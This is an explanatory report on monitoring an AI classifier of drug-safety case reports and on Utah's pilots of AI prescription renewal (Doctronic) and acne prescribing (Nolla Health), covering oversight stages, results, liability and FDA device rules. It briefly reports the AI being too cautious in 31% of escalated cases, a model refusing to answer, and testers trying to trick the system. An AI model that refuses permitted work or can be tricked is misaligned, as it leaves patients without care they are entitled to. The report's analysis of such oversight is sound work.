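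| Model clears a report of a death | A fatal case joins the slow queue or no queue | High | Word search sends mentions of death to an assessor | Daily search of cleared reports | One | Submit the case and look for similar ones | Head of case processing |
| Supplier replaces the model without notice | Misses rise while reports look normal | High | Contract for a dated version | 600 stored serious reports, weekly | More than 12 misses | Restore the old version or start full review | Data science lead |
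| New medicine causes reactions absent from the tests | Misses cluster in one medicine | High | People read all its reports for a year | Extra sample in the second year | Two misses in a month | Return the medicine to human readers | Safety physician |
| New channel shortens messages | Model never receives the serious detail | High | People read every report until 299 serious ones show no miss | Population stability index, monthly | Above 0.25 | Retest the model on that channel | Data science lead |
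| Mailbox link fails silently | Reports wait unseen while deadlines run | Medium | Software checks that every message joins a queue | Daily count for each mailbox | Below the usual range | Restore the link and read the backlog | IT lead |
| Model refuses to answer | Reports could join the wrong queue | Medium | Missing answers count as serious | Daily share without a usable answer | Twice the usual share | Use the word search to decide reading order | IT lead |
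| Sample readers stop noticing misses | Monthly results look better than they are | Medium | Readers cannot see the model's labels | Planted serious reports, quarterly | Fewer than 80% found | Retrain readers and reread recent samples | Data science lead |
| New harm first appears as minor complaints | Correct labels leave the pattern unread | High | None | Statistical screening for signals | None specific to the tool | Analysts read the reports behind any signal | Safety physician |
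| Model fails during a pandemic surge | Too few people for full review | High | Contractor on a retainer | Two-day drill, yearly | Extra readers need over a week to start | Hire a second contractor | Qualified person |

A sceptical inspector would probably start with the first row. Except for reports of deaths, no control in it catches a miss before it takes effect, and the monthly samples would find only about 17 of the 200 misses a year. The inspector could say that the company has planned to break the reporting rules 200 times a year. The company's best defence would be to prove that its assessors used to miss more than 1%, which it can do only if it measured their error rate before launch. A second model might cut the misses to 80 or fewer for about 1,200 hours of extra reading, roughly a tenth of the time that the classifier saves. The company would do better to add this model and lower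 the alarm levels to match, because five misses in one sample would then indicate a much larger fall in performance.

The row on new harms has no guardrail or alarm, because a new harm can go unnoticed even when every report is labeled correctly, as with the early reports about practolol. An inspector might ask who would notice if several patients on one medicine had the same odd complaint. The company's only answer is a statistical screen, which needs several reports under the same code to detect a problem. A safety physician could help close this gap by reading each new medicine's cleared reports together once a month, looking for patterns rather than wrong labels.

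The fallback for a surge is the least convincing part of the plan, because the yearly drill tests far fewer than the 30 or more readers the company would need. An inspector could object that the fallback fails in the conditions most likely to make the model fail. The company should admit in the plan that it could not read every report. It should also set the order in which people would read them, beginning with those the faulty model still labels serious and those on the newest medicines, and state the size of backlog at which it would warn regulators.

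## AI that prescribes without a clinician

A mislabelled case report mainly endangers later patients, but prescribing software can harm the person using it. If the example company's classifier misfiles the report from Lyon, a regulator learns late that a blood pressure tablet may cause fainting. If an app renews the prescription with no record that the woman fainted, she could faint again the next day, perhaps while driving.

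Such an error is also hard to reverse. The example company can rerun a month of reports and send corrections to regulators, whereas a prescriber that discovers a fault can warn patients and stop further supplies, but some patients will already have taken the medicine. Prescribing also has no default as safe as putting a doubtful report in the serious queue, because refusing a renewal can leave a patient without a medicine that prevents strokes.

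Utah is testing this kind of software on patients. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses the relevant profession agree not to enforce certain rules against a company during a limited, supervised trial.

### Renewals by Doctronic

Doctronic, a health technology start-up, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to 12 more. Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with pharmacy dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent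 illness. If it approves the renewal, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient pays $4.

The list of about 190 medicines covers blood pressure, diabetes, depression, asthma and contraception, among other uses. It also appears to include drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) states that it excludes them. The list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely. The memo itself proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

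The memo also proposed guardrails for particular drugs, which is better than one rule for all 190. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, would be removed from the list. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about day 90. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, lists one drug as removed, while a later news report says two were.

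### First prescriptions by Nolla Health

Nolla Health's app began issuing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. Patients fill in a questionnaire and photograph their face, and the software scores the acne and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although the software writes it.

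The Nolla column below combines HealthDay's account with Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may issue | A 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal | A first prescription |
| Excluded | Controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses, any change of treatment | Severe acne, oral drugs, hormones, isotretinoin, pregnancy, weakened immunity, patients under 18 |
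| Sent to a physician | Conflicting records, complex cases, safety concerns, or at a patient's or pharmacist's request | Cases outside the criteria or that raise concerns |
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400 |
| After that | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | At least 10% of prescriptions a month |
| Reports to the state | Monthly, plus complaints and any harm it learns of | Monthly, plus adverse events within 24 hours |

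Accounts of the stages differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes Nolla's last stage as a weekly rather than monthly sample. Nonalgorithmic describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 requests for each group of medicines, but the signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

The Doctronic agreement lists figures to track in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. The state has said that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves on, which leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent. According to HealthDay, August AI, which will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions in a newer pilot, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. A good plan would require both written approval and a numerical threshold.

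Either Doctronic or the state can end the agreement at any time. Patients would then rely on their own doctor or, for a short time, a pharmacist. Utah lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The other 28% of requests went to physicians, who thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of them.

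The 97% figure makes the software look better than it is because only disagreements were reviewed again, the same bias that can distort a test of the classifier. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a blood test showed that a patient's kidneys were failing but the AI never retrieved the result, the physician might well approve the renewal too.

Newer data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October, are less favourable. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the reviewed renewals, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the completed requests, more than 2% of completed requests raised such concerns.

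Doctronic reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents about three months after launch. It also says outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. Both counts depend on someone noticing and reporting harm, and a patient who reacts badly to a medicine may simply not come back for more. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm to the state but not to the drug's manufacturer or the FDA, so a reaction could reach Utah officials without becoming a case report.

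Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approved every renewal. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how the software would perform alone. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's data for the state.

Nolla's pilot is too new to have shown much. The company says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* cites the company's medical adviser as saying that it had tried more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Agreement above 96% means up to 400 disagreements in every 10,000 cases, and their seriousness matters more than their number.

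### Who pays for a mistake

The Doctronic agreement suspends enforcement by the state's licensing division, but patients keep their right to sue. The division also agrees not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on a renewal, so a name on the label does not mean that someone whose licence is at risk has reviewed the case.

Doctronic's terms of service made it harder to sue the company. In May the state found that they denied any liability for malpractice, denied that a doctor-patient relationship existed and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the denial of liability, and lifting the other two terms for renewals. The slides for the licensing board list updated terms among the pilot's improvements. Yet according to Nonalgorithmic, researchers reported in JAMA Internal Medicine on 31 August that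 the terms denied a physician-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance.

The agreement also waives, for the AI, the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It does require a log of every decision, which would help an investigator. But a patient who wanted to prove that the software never asked about bleeding would have to get that log from the company.

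### What 100 or 500 clean cases show

The rule for test sizes, that *n* cases without an error support an error rate below roughly 3/*n*, applies to patients as well as reports. The last column assumes a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

| Patients with no harm | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that this many patients would include a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 10% |
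| 250 | 1 in 84 | 22% |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 39% |
| 1,250 | 1 in 418 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

If Nolla's first 500 patients all do well, the pilot will have shown that the app does not often harm patients. That may be enough for creams whose main side effect is dry skin, but not for a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal in one patient in 200 could kill people. Doctronic's first 250 patients would average little more than one for each medicine on its list, too few to show that any particular drug was safe to renew.

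The first 100 patients are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they look, because a physician who stops a bad prescription also prevents the harm. That stage measures how often the AI proposes something wrong. The harm from prescriptions that nobody stops can be seen only in the later stages, and only if someone follows patients for long enough. For example, some of Nolla's medicines are retinoids, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy. Nolla excludes pregnant patients, but a patient may not know that she is pregnant when she fills in the questionnaire, and any effect on the baby would appear months after the review.

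The final phase also samples too few renewals to catch errors reliably. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and one in 100 was inappropriate, reviewers reading a 5% sample would find no inappropriate renewals in about three months out of five. As with merged duplicates, though, a company can measure the rate of inappropriate renewals by having reviewers read a sample of approvals, if they can see more of the patient's records than the AI did.

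### When prescribing software is a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for each one without relying mainly on the software.

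The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026, explains how it interprets those conditions. The revision gave companies more room to offer a clinician a single recommendation instead of several. It did not extend the exemption to software that deals directly with patients. Doctronic's software would probably fail the last two conditions once physicians stop approving each renewal, and Nolla's would also fail the first because it analyses photographs. (In the EU, software like this would probably be a medical device too, and could then fall under the AI Act's high-risk duties.)

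However, the FDA does not have to enforce the rules against every device. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. The state cannot waive federal law, and its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. A company in this position should plan for the possibility that the FDA changes its mind. It would then need evidence that a device reviewer would accept, which is harder to collect after launch.

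Device rules also address changes to a tool, which Utah's patient counts do not. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That would change the tool that physicians have been checking, but the agreement does not restart the 250-patient count after a change.

For a device, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will test each one and the result it must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but must apply again to go beyond them. For Doctronic, such a plan might allow a looser threshold for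 escalation only if the new version approved no more inappropriate renewals than the old one on a fixed set of cases. Adding new medicines would probably need its own review.

Broader FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices throughout their life. It recommends that makers keep test data separate from training data, and that their applications describe the model and its data, report performance for different patient groups and explain how the maker will monitor the device after sale. The FDA intended even the final version to be a recommendation, and companies should check whether it has replaced the draft. Much of the guidance would serve as a checklist for a prescribing tool whether or not the FDA asks for an application.

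### The evidence behind an autonomous eye test

In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first AI device that reaches a medical conclusion without a clinician, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff in a primary care office take the pictures. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no specialist reads the images first.

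The maker ran a trial for this purpose in 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and compared the device's results with those of an independent centre whose experts graded more detailed images. Among the 819 people whose results they could analyse, the device found 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

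A tool that misses one case in eight would be a poor choice for sorting serious case reports. It was acceptable for diabetic eye screening partly because many people with diabetes get no yearly eye examination and a missed patient should be tested again within a year. The screening tool's false alarms go to a specialist who can correct them, but a wrong prescription from an AI working without a clinician would go to a pharmacy without that check.

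Doctronic's supporters often cite a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which Doctronic's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study, and it tested the diagnosis of new complaints, whereas the pilot renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. Nolla's 10,000 test cases are closer to its own task, but the company ran those tests itself. Neither company has published anything like the eye trial, which set its targets in advance and had an independent panel judge the answers.

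### The case against and the case for

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because doses need adjusting, side effects appear and new medicines interact with old ones. Without one, they said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal, a requirement that ends with the first phase.

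Pharmacists have a more specific objection. The AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but the pharmacist can (Drug Topics, a pharmacy magazine, 2026). The JAMA Internal Medicine article makes a similar point about laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This seems to be the strongest criticism, because a better model would not solve it. Even software that asks excellent questions cannot learn about a rising potassium level from a patient who doesn't know about it.

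Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that human review starts out continuous and becomes occasional. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that individual doctors cannot opt out, because the service deals directly with patients. A doctor who wanted to see a patient before renewing a drug might find that the app had already renewed it.

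Supporters answer that many patients have no doctor to see. The state's memo says that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, says that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035. For acne, Nolla says that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) portrays the doctors' opposition as resistance to cheaper care.

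The need is real, but the state acknowledges on its status page that the office lacks robust evidence of the pilot's benefit, and most of the planned measurements belong to later phases. The service only renews existing prescriptions, so it cannot help people who have never seen a clinician about their condition. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, attributes about 30% of missed medication to friction in getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the medicine, and a $4 renewal does not lower the price at the pharmacy.

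The memo's better argument compares the AI with current practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose records they have never seen, and pharmacists already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. If ordinary renewals get so little scrutiny, an app that asks eight sets of questions every time might be safer. The memo concedes, though, that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

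Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary renewals are wrong, so neither side can show that the app is better or worse. The pilot could provide part of the answer. The state decided not to make access to health records a condition of renewal, but recommended that Doctronic ask patients for permission to retrieve them. For patients who agree, a physician could judge each renewal first from what the AI saw and then with the full record, and count how often the record changed the decision. The result might not apply to patients who refuse, since they may differ from those who agree. But if the record changed one decision in 50, Doctronic would have good reason to require the record before letting the software renew a prescription alone.
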